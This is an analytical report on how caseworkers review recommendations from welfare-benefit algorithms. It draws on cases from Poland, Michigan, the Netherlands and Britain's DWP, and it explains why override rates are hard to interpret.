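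Policy factors include the official rules and the signals that come with them. In Poland, the government told caseworkers that the final decision was theirs, while the software notified them that it registered every change. Organisational factors include working conditions and the attitude of managers, whom an earlier article by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describes as intermediaries between national policy and staff. Caseworkers with the same software and legal powers may therefore have different amounts of freedom, depending on whether their managers treat the result as final.

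Professional factors concern how caseworkers understand their job. The earlier article discusses how caseworkers differed in how much responsibility they took for the decision. A caseworker who sees profiling as a form to complete has less reason to question the result than one who sees it as an assessment of a person. Technological factors come from the software, such as what appears on the screen and how many steps an override takes.

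If caseworkers confirm recommendations mainly because of how people process advice, they should miss errors at similar rates wherever they work. If the main cause is the office, caseworkers using the same software should behave differently in different places, and some should confirm results they doubt. The Polish evidence favours this contextual explanation. Some job centres made no overrides in the first half-year while others did, and a third of the caseworkers surveyed later said they usually or always kept results they doubted. A failure to notice problems cannot explain why those caseworkers kept the results.

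The survey provides less evidence about caseworkers who never became suspicious. Automation bias may have influenced them, and a questionnaire about doubtful results would not reveal it. The offices also served different claimants, which could explain some of the variation between offices.

The disagreement affects how much anyone can expect from reform. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people cannot perform the oversight such policies demand, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed tools. Sztandar-Sztanderska's account leaves more room for improvement, because an agency can change its caseloads, rules and screens. Both explanations can be true, since tired people with long queues take more mental shortcuts, and working conditions can therefore produce the bias that psychologists measure.

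### Lack of time

Time pressure limits how much a caseworker can think about the information on the screen and prevents them from collecting information that is missing from it. Nadia's caseworker could compare her form with the register in a minute, but reaching her by phone and waiting for her son's rental contract could take days.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how advice from an AI system affected medical experts' judgement. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw the advice and could revise their estimates. The advice moved the estimate across a 25 per cent threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. Correct advice fixed a mistaken estimate in 29 of these, and wrong advice spoiled a correct one in 38. The paper therefore put the rate of automation bias at about 7 per cent.

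The rate stayed at about 7 per cent under time pressure, but the errors were larger. Experts who followed wrong advice in a hurry ended up further from the true value. The researchers had only 38 such cases and did not test this pattern statistically. Earlier studies had suggested a stronger effect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure may have increased reliance on automated advice, and Beck and colleagues cite a finding that people stick more closely to an initial suggestion when they have little time.

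The problem is probably worse in welfare offices than in the pathology experiment. Extra time only lets a pathologist look longer at a tissue sample that is already in full view, whereas a caseworker often needs that time to find a fact that the software lacks. In Poland, most profiling interviews lasted no more than four minutes, so caseworkers had little chance to learn anything that could contradict the score.

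The obvious remedy is protected time, a minimum period for each review that managers cannot cut when the queue grows. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to give reviewers dedicated time to analyse and overturn decisions. Experiments have varied time pressure in laboratories and hospitals, but none of the studies above gave benefit caseworkers more time and counted the errors they found. An agency could test this fairly simply by lowering the caseload in some offices and planting the same wrong recommendations in every office.

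### Missing reasons

To override a recommendation, a caseworker needs evidence against it, and a score alone gives little indication of what to check. If the software shows only "risk: 70 per cent", the caseworker can't tell whether the number comes from an undeclared bank account or a change of address, and so doesn't know which document to ask for.

de Troya and colleagues list opaque decision logic as a hazard in their analysis of Avola, and they connect it with caseworkers relying on the tool too much. They also describe a gap in what caseworkers can learn afterwards. When a claimant complains, the municipality passes the complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case. Since the city keeps no error figures, staff may handle complaints one at a time without seeing a pattern. A caseworker who discovers that the register was out of date could then correct one refusal while colleagues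 down the corridor go on confirming others with the same fault.

Designers usually propose showing the reasons next to the score. In an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants saw plus and minus signs beside each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview result. The researchers also told them whether the model had taken gender and nationality into account, and warned those with the discriminatory model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed the discriminatory model as often as the neutral one. In the experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people who were given an explanation likewise did not learn to reject poor recommendations. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the advice was correct.

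These experiments tested explanations of how a model weighs its inputs. But a benefits caseworker often needs to see the inputs themselves, such as the list of household members that would expose the mistake in Nadia's case. The disappointing results therefore do not show whether a list of source data would help caseworkers catch factual errors.

Source data would help caseworkers less when a scoring rule is badly designed. For example, they would need data on outcomes to see that the Polish system gave too many points for speaking no foreign language.

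### The work and exposure that come with an override

Accepting a software recommendation usually takes one click, while rejecting it may involve a written explanation and a conversation with a supervisor. In their analysis of Avola, de Troya and colleagues show how this extra effort could make a caseworker's review ineffective.

The researchers used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from industrial safety that treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts begin with a loss to prevent, such as an eligible person being denied a benefit. They then map who directs and informs whom, from the software up to the city council. Next they look for unsafe actions at each point, including failures to act when action is needed. Finally they write scenarios that explain how the failure could happen. When a caseworker approves a wrong refusal, that counts as a failure to act, because the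 caseworker was supposed to stop it.

A legal adviser from a civil society organisation suggested one possible cause of this failure, the written justification that caseworkers may owe quality assurance staff for each departure from Avola. If those staff check only departures, the consequences for the caseworker look like this:

| Caseworker's decision | Recommendation was right | Recommendation was wrong |
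|---|---|---|
| Confirms it | No report and no check | No report and no check, unless the claimant complains |
| Overrides it | Writes a report, and checkers may criticise the decision | Writes a report, and checkers may accept the decision |

Confirming is the easier choice in both columns. A caseworker who wrongly confirms Nadia's refusal makes a serious mistake that the internal check will not find, while one who correctly grants the benefit has to write a report and persuade a colleague. If the report takes ten minutes and the caseworker has twelve minutes per file, one override uses up most of the time meant for the next claimant.

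The analysis identifies possible failures but is not based on observing caseworkers, and none of its eight participants was one. Nobody measured how long caseworkers in the city take to write a justification or how often they avoid writing one. The evidence that staff respond to a duty to write justifications comes mainly from Poland, where caseworkers had to justify only overrides and tended to avoid overriding.

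An experiment by Beck and colleagues isolates the effect of the extra work involved in correcting a recommendation. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong engaged less with the task and accepted more incorrect suggestions than those who did not. A bonus for accurate work had no consistent effect. The participants were online workers with no supervisor to fear, so the extra effort alone was enough to discourage corrections. Caseworkers in a benefits office would also worry about criticism.

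A duty to give reasons does not always weaken review, however. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and take in more information, which reduces automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites research in which social accountability had this effect. The effect may depend on whether people must defend every decision, which gives them a reason to examine the case, or only disagreement with the recommendation, which gives them a reason to agree.

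One remedy that follows from this reasoning is to require caseworkers to justify accepting a recommendation as well as overriding it. This would remove the advantage of confirming, but a caseworker who handled forty files a day and spent three minutes explaining each decision would lose two hours of an eight-hour day. People under that pressure tend to paste in stock phrases, and writing "recommendation checked and correct" in forty files does not prove that anyone checked them. An agency could reduce the burden by requiring reasons only in serious cases, such as refusals, or by having quality assurance staff examine a random sample of confirmed decisions. The research on accountability supports the general idea, but none of these studies compares requiring reasons for every decision with requiring them only for overrides.

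### Doubt about authority

Caseworkers may have the time and evidence to override a recommendation but be unsure whether they are allowed to. Written rules often leave the decision to the caseworker without specifying whether they may override a recommendation because a record is wrong, because the rule seems unfair in this case, or because the claimant would be better off in another group. Caseworkers who don't know will usually find it safer to accept the recommendation, since a supervisor can blame the software for a bad recommendation but not for a bad override.

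The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed after their experiment asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. They also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair if the two conflicted. Only 13 people took part in these interviews and workshops, and they worked in personnel and banking. Still, a benefits caseworker whose office has targets for speed or savings could face a similar conflict, and stating that "the human has the final say" would not resolve it.

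Agencies could respond with written examples of justified overrides, a named person to consult, and a promise not to penalise caseworkers for reasonable overrides that turn out to be wrong. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban ask for this kind of support, but no experiment discussed above tests it. Guidance could also list the tool's known faults, such as outdated addresses or missing answer options. This would authorise caseworkers to question the software and show them where to look, whereas the Polish manual directed suspicion at claimants.

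## Human review of fraud flags and benefit refusals

Nadia's caseworker can overturn the refusal of her benefits with one document, her son's rental contract. A fraud flag is harder to clear. If software flagged Nadia because her bank records resembled those of people who had hidden earnings, she would have to show that she had no other income, which no single document can prove.

A fraud finding also involves more questions than a refusal. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) counts an overpayment as fraud if the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, and the department suspects intent. Without that suspicion, it is claimant error. If the department made the mistake, it is official error. A reviewer has to decide whether an overpayment happened, who caused it and what the claimant meant to do. Officials disagree about the answers. According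 to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), DWP sometimes blames claimants for misreporting income from other benefits when its own records show what those benefits are.

Fraud is usually rare, so even when a model is fairly accurate, most of the people it flags can be honest. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent ones and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 160 fraudulent applications and 490 honest ones, and a caseworker who confirms every flag will wrongly accuse all the honest applicants it flagged.

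A wrong refusal deprives a claimant of money from that day on, while a wrong fraud finding can also create a debt for money already spent, plus a penalty. Dedyaev classifies welfare algorithms by who bears the burden of such false alarms, which is the state in systems oriented towards support and the claimant in systems oriented towards control. A review before payment stops or a debt begins moves some of this burden back to the state, because an official spends time checking the case.

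### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reconstructs the process from court documents and interviews with lawyers. The software searched employer and claimant records for signs of fraud, then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's mailbox on the benefits website and allowed ten days for a reply. A letter announcing the fraud charge followed. After a 30-day appeal period, the system began taking money from the person's wages and tax refunds.

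People who no longer claimed benefits had little reason to check that mailbox, and some cases went back as far as 2007, according to Government Technology. According to an account in the files of the Maryland General Assembly, Michigan had the highest fraud penalty in the country and could also refer people for prosecution.

In many cases, no official reviewed the finding. Undark reports that the agency later acknowledged this was true of the majority, but the agency's 2017 figures suggest slightly less than half. The agency counted more than 20,000 fully automated cases and about 28,000 that the computer had identified but that had "some level of staff involvement". It did not specify whether staff investigated these cases or just processed the results.

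Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) reports that state officials defended MiDAS in 2015 by saying that it saved money, streamlined the work and rooted out fraud. Unemployment lawyers had noticed a sharp rise in appeals by people accused of fraud, many of whom won. They investigated and found that the software was generating accusations without human review. In August 2015, the agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings and said that only trained staff would make fraud findings from then on.

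Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, pressed for an inquiry. The agency then reviewed 22,427 automated findings and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong, according to a Guardian report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) puts the total number of fraud cases from the period at 53,633, and Levin called for a review of all of them. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state reassigned the agency's director to special projects in January 2017.

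### What the staff-involved cases can show

In May 2017 the agency published interim results for the cases that had involved staff. It had reviewed 14,454 of the 28,000 cases, upholding 7,582 fraud findings and reversing 6,872, or 47.5 per cent. That is about half the error rate of the automated group, but the comparison can't show that human involvement prevented half the errors.

The agency had not assigned cases to the two groups at random. Staff may have handled different types of claim, or claims in which the person had answered the questionnaire, and those claims might have contained fewer mistakes to begin with. The reviews also took place at different times, and the second was only half finished. In both reviews, the agency was checking its own work.

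The reasons for the reversals show how much the mix of cases could matter. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) lists five reasons. The case numbers in the table below are calculated from its percentages, and the last column lists what could have prevented each kind of error.

| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals | Approximate cases | Possible safeguard |
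|---|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% | 4,950 | A different rule, or weekly wage records |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% | 1,030 | Reaching the claimant before deciding |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 515 | Waiting longer, or reopening the case |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | 345 | Checking the benefit calculation |
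| The state hearing system returned the case | 0.5% | 35 | Depends on the case |

The averaging rule could make an honest person look fraudulent. For example, a worker might earn 1,300 dollars a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other eight. The employer reports 6,500 dollars for the quarter. The rule spreads this evenly over the 13 weeks, so the worker appears to have earned 500 dollars a week while claiming benefits and to have hidden those wages.

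About 34 per cent of the staff-involved cases that the agency reviewed relied on averaged wages. The agency reversed all of these and about 20 per cent of the rest. If staff made no difference, the same reversal rates would apply to the automated group. That group's error rate would then be 93 per cent, the rate the first review found, if 91 per cent of its findings relied on averaged wages. A different mix of cases could therefore produce the whole gap between the two groups, though this does not show that staff had no effect.

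The figures also help separate the effects of a bad rule from those of weak review. Without the reversals due to wage averaging, the agency would have reversed about 13 per cent of the staff-involved findings rather than 47.5 per cent. Staff who averaged wages were following agency practice, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. But the two causes overlap, because an official with enough time and authority could have asked the employer for weekly figures before accusing anyone.

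A reversal did not always prove that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed averaged-wage cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and it said persuading employers to do so was often hard. Some of those claimants may have worked while claiming, but the state had lacked the evidence to accuse them.

The number of people wrongly accused is therefore uncertain. The Ford School (2024), the University of Michigan's public policy school, puts it at about 40,000, but this matches the agency's count of everyone involved in the cases under review, including people whose fraud findings the agency upheld. If the 47.5 per cent rate held for all 28,000 staff-involved cases, there would be about 34,000 wrong findings across the two reviews, but fewer people wrongly accused, because some had more than one.

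The agency owed refunds in 13 per cent of the reversed cases that had involved staff, and paid out 722,093 dollars. It said it had never collected the penalty in many of the others. People who sued over MiDAS waited nearly nine years for a settlement, in which the state agreed to pay 20 million dollars. Dedyaev contrasts this with the single administrative decision it took to switch the system on.

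### The Dutch childcare benefit model

In Michigan, the software could issue fraud accusations without any official looking at the case. The Dutch tax authority sent flagged applications to officials but didn't tell them why the model had flagged an application.

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours. In 2013, it began using a risk classification model that learned from earlier correct and incorrect applications and gave each new one a risk score. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about what had produced a high score.

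An official who isn't told why an application was flagged has to check the whole application or ask the parent to prove everything in it. The parent can't respond to a specific doubt either, because nobody can say what it is. According to Amnesty, parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no useful answer.

The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority argued that nationality mattered because foreign parents needed lawful residence to qualify. The Dutch Data Protection Authority rejected this defence in 2020, finding that the tax authority did not need nationality to assess the risk and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. A reviewer who saw only the final score could not have noticed that nationality had raised it.

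Much of the financial harm came instead from the tax authority's interpretation of the law, under which parents had to repay the whole benefit if they could not show that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. A parent who had received 9,000 euros and could prove only 700 of a 1,000-euro contribution might have to return all 9,000. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for such cases, accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Even an official who examined a file carefully and found a real shortfall of 300 euros could have ruined the family by applying the rule.

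The model selected only some of the victims. A separate fraud team targeted childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of parents who used them. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 such families in 2017. Their lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament uncovered more cases over the next two years. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

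Better explanations of the risk score might have helped parents whom the model selected for the wrong reason, but they would not have helped families whom the fraud team singled out. They also would not have reduced the debts from all-or-nothing repayment.

### Universal Credit advances in Britain

Caseworkers who review requests for Universal Credit advances also don't see the model's risk score, in this case because DWP deliberately withholds it. An advance is an early payment that helps new claimants with bills until their first regular payment. DWP used to pay an advance only after the claimant had attended an appointment and had their circumstances verified. Since May 2022, a machine learning model has scored each request for the likelihood of fraud and sent those above a threshold to a caseworker.

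DWP pauses the payment until the caseworker responds. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, states that the caseworker "reviews all available and relevant information" and approves or declines the request. The department mixes high-risk requests with a control group that includes requests the model rates as low-risk. It does not tell the caseworker the score or that the model made the referral.

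Hiding the risk score is a sensible defence against automation bias, because caseworkers cannot defer to a score they do not see. It also makes refusal rates useful evidence, because if caseworkers refuse high-risk requests more often without knowing which ones they are, the difference probably comes from the requests themselves. But caseworkers still know that someone or something has referred the request, and the payment has already stopped.

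The Dutch case shows the harm of hiding too much. A caseworker doesn't need the score but can benefit from knowing the reason for a flag, such as two records giving different addresses. DWP's transparency record does not list such reasons among the information caseworkers receive. The department withholds other details, including how often it uses the model, saying that publishing them could help fraudsters.

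DWP calls the human decision "the ultimate safeguard" and defends the model as less burdensome than checking everyone. The department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, and fully checking each one would slow payments to honest people. Among requests that the model flagged and a caseworker then approved, the median delay was one day. Advances that no fraud control flagged usually arrived on the day of the request. The median does not show how long the longest waits were, and it excludes people whom caseworkers wrongly refused.

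According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), DWP estimates that the model prevented £4.4 million of overpayments over three years. The department cannot separate the cost of the model from its other spending on data analysis, so these figures do not show whether the model saved more than it cost.

### How DWP measures a correct flag

DWP published its first detailed fairness assessment of the model in July 2025, after the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee asked it to share earlier results. The assessment compares how often the model flagged each group with how often caseworkers then refused the request. A figure of 1 means the group had the same rate as the comparison group. The comparison group was people aged 35 to 44 for age and UK nationals for nationality.

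| Group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood of refusal after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

DWP advises caution about the figure for people aged 66 and over, which looks alarming but comes from only 0.1 per cent of the data. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more informative. Suppose the model flags 10 of every 1,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and caseworkers refuse three of those and approve seven. With the ratios in the table, the model would flag 28 of every 1,000 from people aged 55 to 65, and caseworkers would refuse about five and approve 23. Per 1,000 requests, the older group would have more than three times as many held up for review and then approved.

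Flags led to refusal about as often for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. But the model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so their approved requests were also more than twice as likely to be held up. The National Audit Office points out that a flag requires people to find and supply extra evidence, a burden that falls disproportionately on the groups the model flags too often. Even when a caseworker approves the payment, the claimant has already spent time gathering that evidence.

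Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP defended an earlier fairness analysis by saying it had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" because its safeguards, including the human decision, applied to all customers. But if the model flags one group more often, that group still faces more checks, even if everyone flagged gets the same review.

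DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) treats a flag as correct if a caseworker refused payment, and nobody checks separately whether the refusal was right. Suppose a flagged claimant is honest but has just moved and cannot produce a tenancy agreement in time, so the caseworker refuses the advance. The statistics would count this mistaken refusal as fraud that the model correctly detected.

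This could hide unfairness as well as error. If people who had recently arrived in Britain found it harder to supply documents, caseworkers might wrongly refuse more of them. That would raise the refusal rate for non-UK nationals and make the model's flags look more accurate. The published data do not show that this happens, but the measure could not detect it if it did.

The department's main claim about performance depends on the same measure. The department found that flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be refused as those in a random sample, which is good evidence that the model finds requests that caseworkers consider suspicious. The assessment gives this ratio but not the two refusal rates. If caseworkers refused 3 per cent of the random sample, they would refuse 8.7 per cent of flagged requests, whereas a 20 per cent refusal rate in the sample would mean 58 per cent for flagged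 requests.

DWP also feeds review outcomes back into the model, according to the National Audit Office. A wrong refusal could therefore cause the model to flag similar people in future. Rotterdam used caseworkers' assessments more directly, as data for a fraud model. DWP could check for wrong refusals by having a second caseworker, unaware of the first decision, examine a random sample of refusals and gather any missing evidence.

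### New checks and new assurances in 2026

DWP promised in the 2025 assessment to retrain the model and measure the disparities again. Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law that DWP could analyse, because too few of the people flagged had answered its optional equality questions. The Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* states that the model discriminated against older people, people with disabilities and people of certain nationalities. DWP's figures are consistent with the concern about older people. They give less support on disability, since people who reported an illness were 0.37 times as likely as others to be flagged. But reporting an illness is not the same as having a disability in law, and the Public Law Project was drawing on earlier evidence.

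In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that DWP had shown the IMA, partly through classified information that outsiders cannot check, that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. The IMA was satisfied with the safeguards. The finding about nationality is compatible with the higher flag rate for non-UK nationals, because other information in a claim may be related to nationality.

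The National Audit Office's July 2026 audit covers fraud and error across the benefit system and does not assess the advances model. It reports that Universal Credit overpayments fell from 9.7 to 8.5 per cent of spending in a year, mostly because there was less fraud relating to earnings. That fall is little evidence about the model, which deals only with advances.

In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023 and what proportion had been upheld. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the minister's reply that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" leaves room for the advances model, which refers requests to a caseworker for review. The minister gave no figures for those referrals or their outcomes.

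The other model DWP is testing would choose existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review. Until now, these claims have been picked by simple rules and random selection. The review is far more thorough than anything in the Polish job centres. The claimant has two weeks to send evidence, which an agent studies before interviewing the claimant by phone. In 2024–25 each agent completed about one review a day.

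Agents found errors in 20 per cent of the claims they reviewed that year, while DWP found errors in 24 per cent of a random sample checked for its annual statistics. The department told the National Audit Office that the two figures are hard to compare, because the annual exercise counts errors as small as ten pence while the reviews look for larger ones. Even so, four out of five people whom DWP selected for review had to prove a claim that was already correct. Those who miss the two-week deadline for sending evidence risk having their payments suspended, and careful review by an agent can't help them if the evidence never arrives.

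### Appeals as evidence of failed review

If a caseworker confirms a wrong recommendation, an appeal may be the first time anyone examines the case properly. Appeals are therefore some of the best evidence of failed review, but their number and success rate are easy to misread.

Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that a Michigan state audit in February 2016 found that hearings had upheld only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings. People who know they are innocent may be more likely to appeal, so this figure alone did not prove that 92 per cent of all findings were wrong. The agency's later review of automated cases found almost the same error rate, so in hindsight the appeal results look like a reliable warning.

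A second audit, in April 2016, found that in 2014 the agency did not give accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. Poor notice hides errors from the agency as well as from claimants. Suppose an agency wrongly accuses 1,000 people, but only 100 see the letter in time. If 40 of them appeal and 36 win, the 90 per cent success rate points to a serious problem. But an official who compares the 36 successful appeals with the 1,000 fraud findings may conclude that the system is wrong less than 4 per cent of the time.

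In Michigan, better review would have prevented some of the accusations, but more people could have corrected the rest before the state took their wages if they had received better notice. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe human oversight as one of several standard practices for holding agencies to account, and the Michigan case shows why it cannot replace the others.

In the Netherlands, parents could appeal and still lose because the courts accepted the rule that they had to repay everything. A loss showed that officials had applied the rule as the courts then understood it, but not that the model had flagged the right people or that the debts were fair. When the Council of State changed its interpretation in 2019, the same kind of decision became open to challenge on the same facts.

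DWP says claimants can appeal decisions on advances "as standard", with no separate process for the model. Refused claimants may not think an appeal worthwhile, since they can submit another request or wait for their first regular payment. A low number of appeals would therefore be weak evidence that caseworkers decided correctly. To learn from the appeals it does receive, DWP would have to trace each one to its referral and compare the results for flagged requests with those for the control group.

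## What an override rate shows

Override rates are available much sooner than appeals, because the software can log every decision that departs from its recommendation. Appeals also come only from claimants who know how to bring them. Agencies, critics and regulators all use override rates as evidence about human review, but they draw opposite conclusions from similar numbers.

### Opposite readings of the same rate

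In the first half-year of profiling in Poland, the override rate was 0.58 per cent. The labour ministry took this low rate as a sign that its tool worked, while AlgorithmWatch attributed it to a lack of time and a fear of supervisors.

The same ambiguity arose in Spain, where an external audit found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses domestic violence risk, in 95 per cent of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor accepts in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also questions whether the officers were using their own judgement.

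Agencies sometimes treat overrides as evidence against the tool, as the Polish developers proposed to do. DWP's accuracy measure has a similar effect, because every approval after a flag lowers the model's measured accuracy. The opposite argument, that frequent overrides prove reviewers' independence, is harder to document in benefit administration. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, cautions that a high correction rate does not by itself show desirable oversight.

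Regulators treat habitual agreement as a warning sign. Binns and Gallo, in *Automated Decision Making*, wrote for Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a recommendation. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) names automation bias and output that reviewers struggle to understand as risks behind routine agreement. But agreement can also follow a careful check, and Green objects that policies reject rubber-stamping without giving a standard for judging whether a particular form of review is meaningful.

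### What the rate is made of

An override rate mixes two kinds of decision, overrides of wrong recommendations and overrides of right ones. Four quantities describe the mixture:

- *r* is the override rate.
- *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong.
- *s* is the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers override.
- *f* is the share of right recommendations that caseworkers override.

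Out of *N* recommendations, *e*·*N* are wrong, and caseworkers override *e*·*s*·*N* of them. The remaining (1 − *e*)·*N* are right, and caseworkers override (1 − *e*)·*f*·*N* of those. Adding the two groups of overrides and dividing by *N* gives

*r* = *e*·*s* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Caseworkers who review well override a large share of the wrong recommendations and a small share of the correct ones. The log records only the overall override rate, which is not enough to determine either share or the software's error rate. Even an agency that knew the error rate could not calculate the two shares from the override rate alone.

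The formula does, however, set an upper limit on *s*. Solving for *s* gives *s* = [*r* − (1 − *e*)·*f*] / *e*, and since *f* cannot be negative, *s* cannot exceed *r*/*e*. The table applies this limit to 10,000 profiles with 58 overrides, the early Polish rate.

| If this share of profiles was wrong | Wrong profiles | Most that caseworkers could have overridden | Upper limit on *s* | Fewest wrong profiles left unchanged |
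|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 58 | 5.8% | 942 |
| 1% | 100 | 58 | 58% | 42 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 50 | 100% | 0 |

The lower limit on *s* is zero in every row, because all 58 overrides could have replaced correct profiles. The upper limits are generous, because a caseworker choosing among three profiles could replace one wrong profile with another.

Both sides of the Polish argument therefore relied on an error rate, *e*, that nobody had measured. The ministry's reading is correct only if *e* is very small, and the critics' only if it is well above 0.58 per cent. The critics' assumption is more plausible, given the short interviews, the odd scoring rules and the caseworkers who admitted keeping results they doubted. But this evidence comes from studying the tool and its users, and the override rate adds little to it.

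High rates are just as ambiguous. Suppose caseworkers override 400 of 1,000 recommendations. If 500 were wrong, the tool was very poor and the caseworkers may have caught as many as 80 per cent of its errors. If only 100 were wrong, the caseworkers overrode at least 300 right recommendations, and so introduced more errors than the tool made.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that if staff suddenly overrule the software less often, senior staff should find out why and whether the process or the training needs to change. Suppose a benefits office starts with 100 wrong recommendations in every 1,000, and its caseworkers override 50 of those and 9 correct ones, a rate of 5.9 per cent. The rate then falls to 2 per cent, or 20 overrides per 1,000. Programmers may have repaired a fault, leaving only 20 wrong recommendations, of which caseworkers override 10, along with 10 correct ones. Or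 the software may still make 100 wrong recommendations, while caseworkers with less time override only 11 of them and the same 9 correct ones. Senior staff cannot tell from the rate alone whether the software has improved or the review has got worse.

### Two caseworkers with the same rate

Ines and Tomas are invented caseworkers who each review 1,000 recommendations to grant or refuse a benefit. In each set, 100 recommendations are wrong.

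| | Ines | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, out of 100 | 50 | 6 |
| Right recommendations overridden, out of 900 | 9 | 53 |
| Override rate (*r*) | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Share of wrong recommendations overridden (*s*) | 50% | 6% |
| Share of right recommendations overridden (*f*) | 1% | 5.9% |
| Correct decisions after review | 941 | 853 |

Without any review, 900 of the decisions would have been correct. Ines's overrides increased that number by 41, while Tomas's reduced it by 47. Tomas would have done about as well by overriding every seventeenth file without opening it. A manager who compared only their override rates would think they worked equally well.

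Signal detection theory describes the difference more precisely. Each file contains some evidence that the recommendation is wrong. Wrong recommendations usually come with more such evidence than right ones, but the two groups overlap, since a claimant's mistake on a form can make a right recommendation look doubtful. A caseworker overrides when the evidence passes a personal threshold.

A caseworker's sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence in the two groups, measured in standard deviations. If the evidence in both groups follows a normal curve of the same width, then *d′* = *z*(*s*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Ines's *d′* is 0 − (−2.33), or 2.33. Tomas's is −1.55 − (−1.56), or about 0.01, so he can barely tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

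The threshold is a separate matter. Ines could keep the same sensitivity and ask for more or less evidence before she overrides:

| Evidence Ines requires | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | 22 | 1 | 2.3% | 921 |
| As before | 50 | 9 | 5.9% | 941 |
| Less | 75 | 45 | 12.0% | 930 |

The caseworker's override rate varies fivefold although her ability to recognise an error stays the same. A duty to justify overrides probably raises caseworkers' threshold for overriding, so they make fewer overrides, both correct and mistaken. Showing them the list of household members would increase their sensitivity to errors by giving them better evidence. An agency that wants to improve review needs to know whether the problem is the threshold or the sensitivity.

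The threshold that produces the most correct decisions may not be the best one. If all 1,000 recommendations were refusals, moving from the middle row to the bottom one would give the benefit to 25 more eligible people and 36 more ineligible ones. An agency that considers a wrongful refusal twice as harmful as a wrongful payment would prefer the bottom row.

### How counting can mislead

Some figures, such as the 49.3 per cent of Polish caseworkers who changed at least one profile, count caseworkers instead of cases. That share rises with caseload even when nobody reviews more carefully. If caseworkers overrode cases at random, with a 0.58 per cent chance for each case, about 49 per cent of those with 117 cases would make at least one override, compared with about 95 per cent of those with 500 cases.

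The override rate also depends on which claims are counted. Suppose software processes 10,000 claims and sends only its 500 proposed refusals to caseworkers, who override 25. The agency could report an override rate of 0.25 per cent of all claims or 5 per cent of the claims caseworkers reviewed.

Logs can miss corrections. Nadia's caseworker could override the refusal, or could correct her son's address and run the calculation again. After the address was corrected, the software would recommend granting the benefit and the caseworker would accept. If the log kept only the latest recommendation, it would show this as agreement. Correcting the address would also be better than overriding the refusal, because an override might help Nadia only this month, and the old address could produce the same refusal next month.

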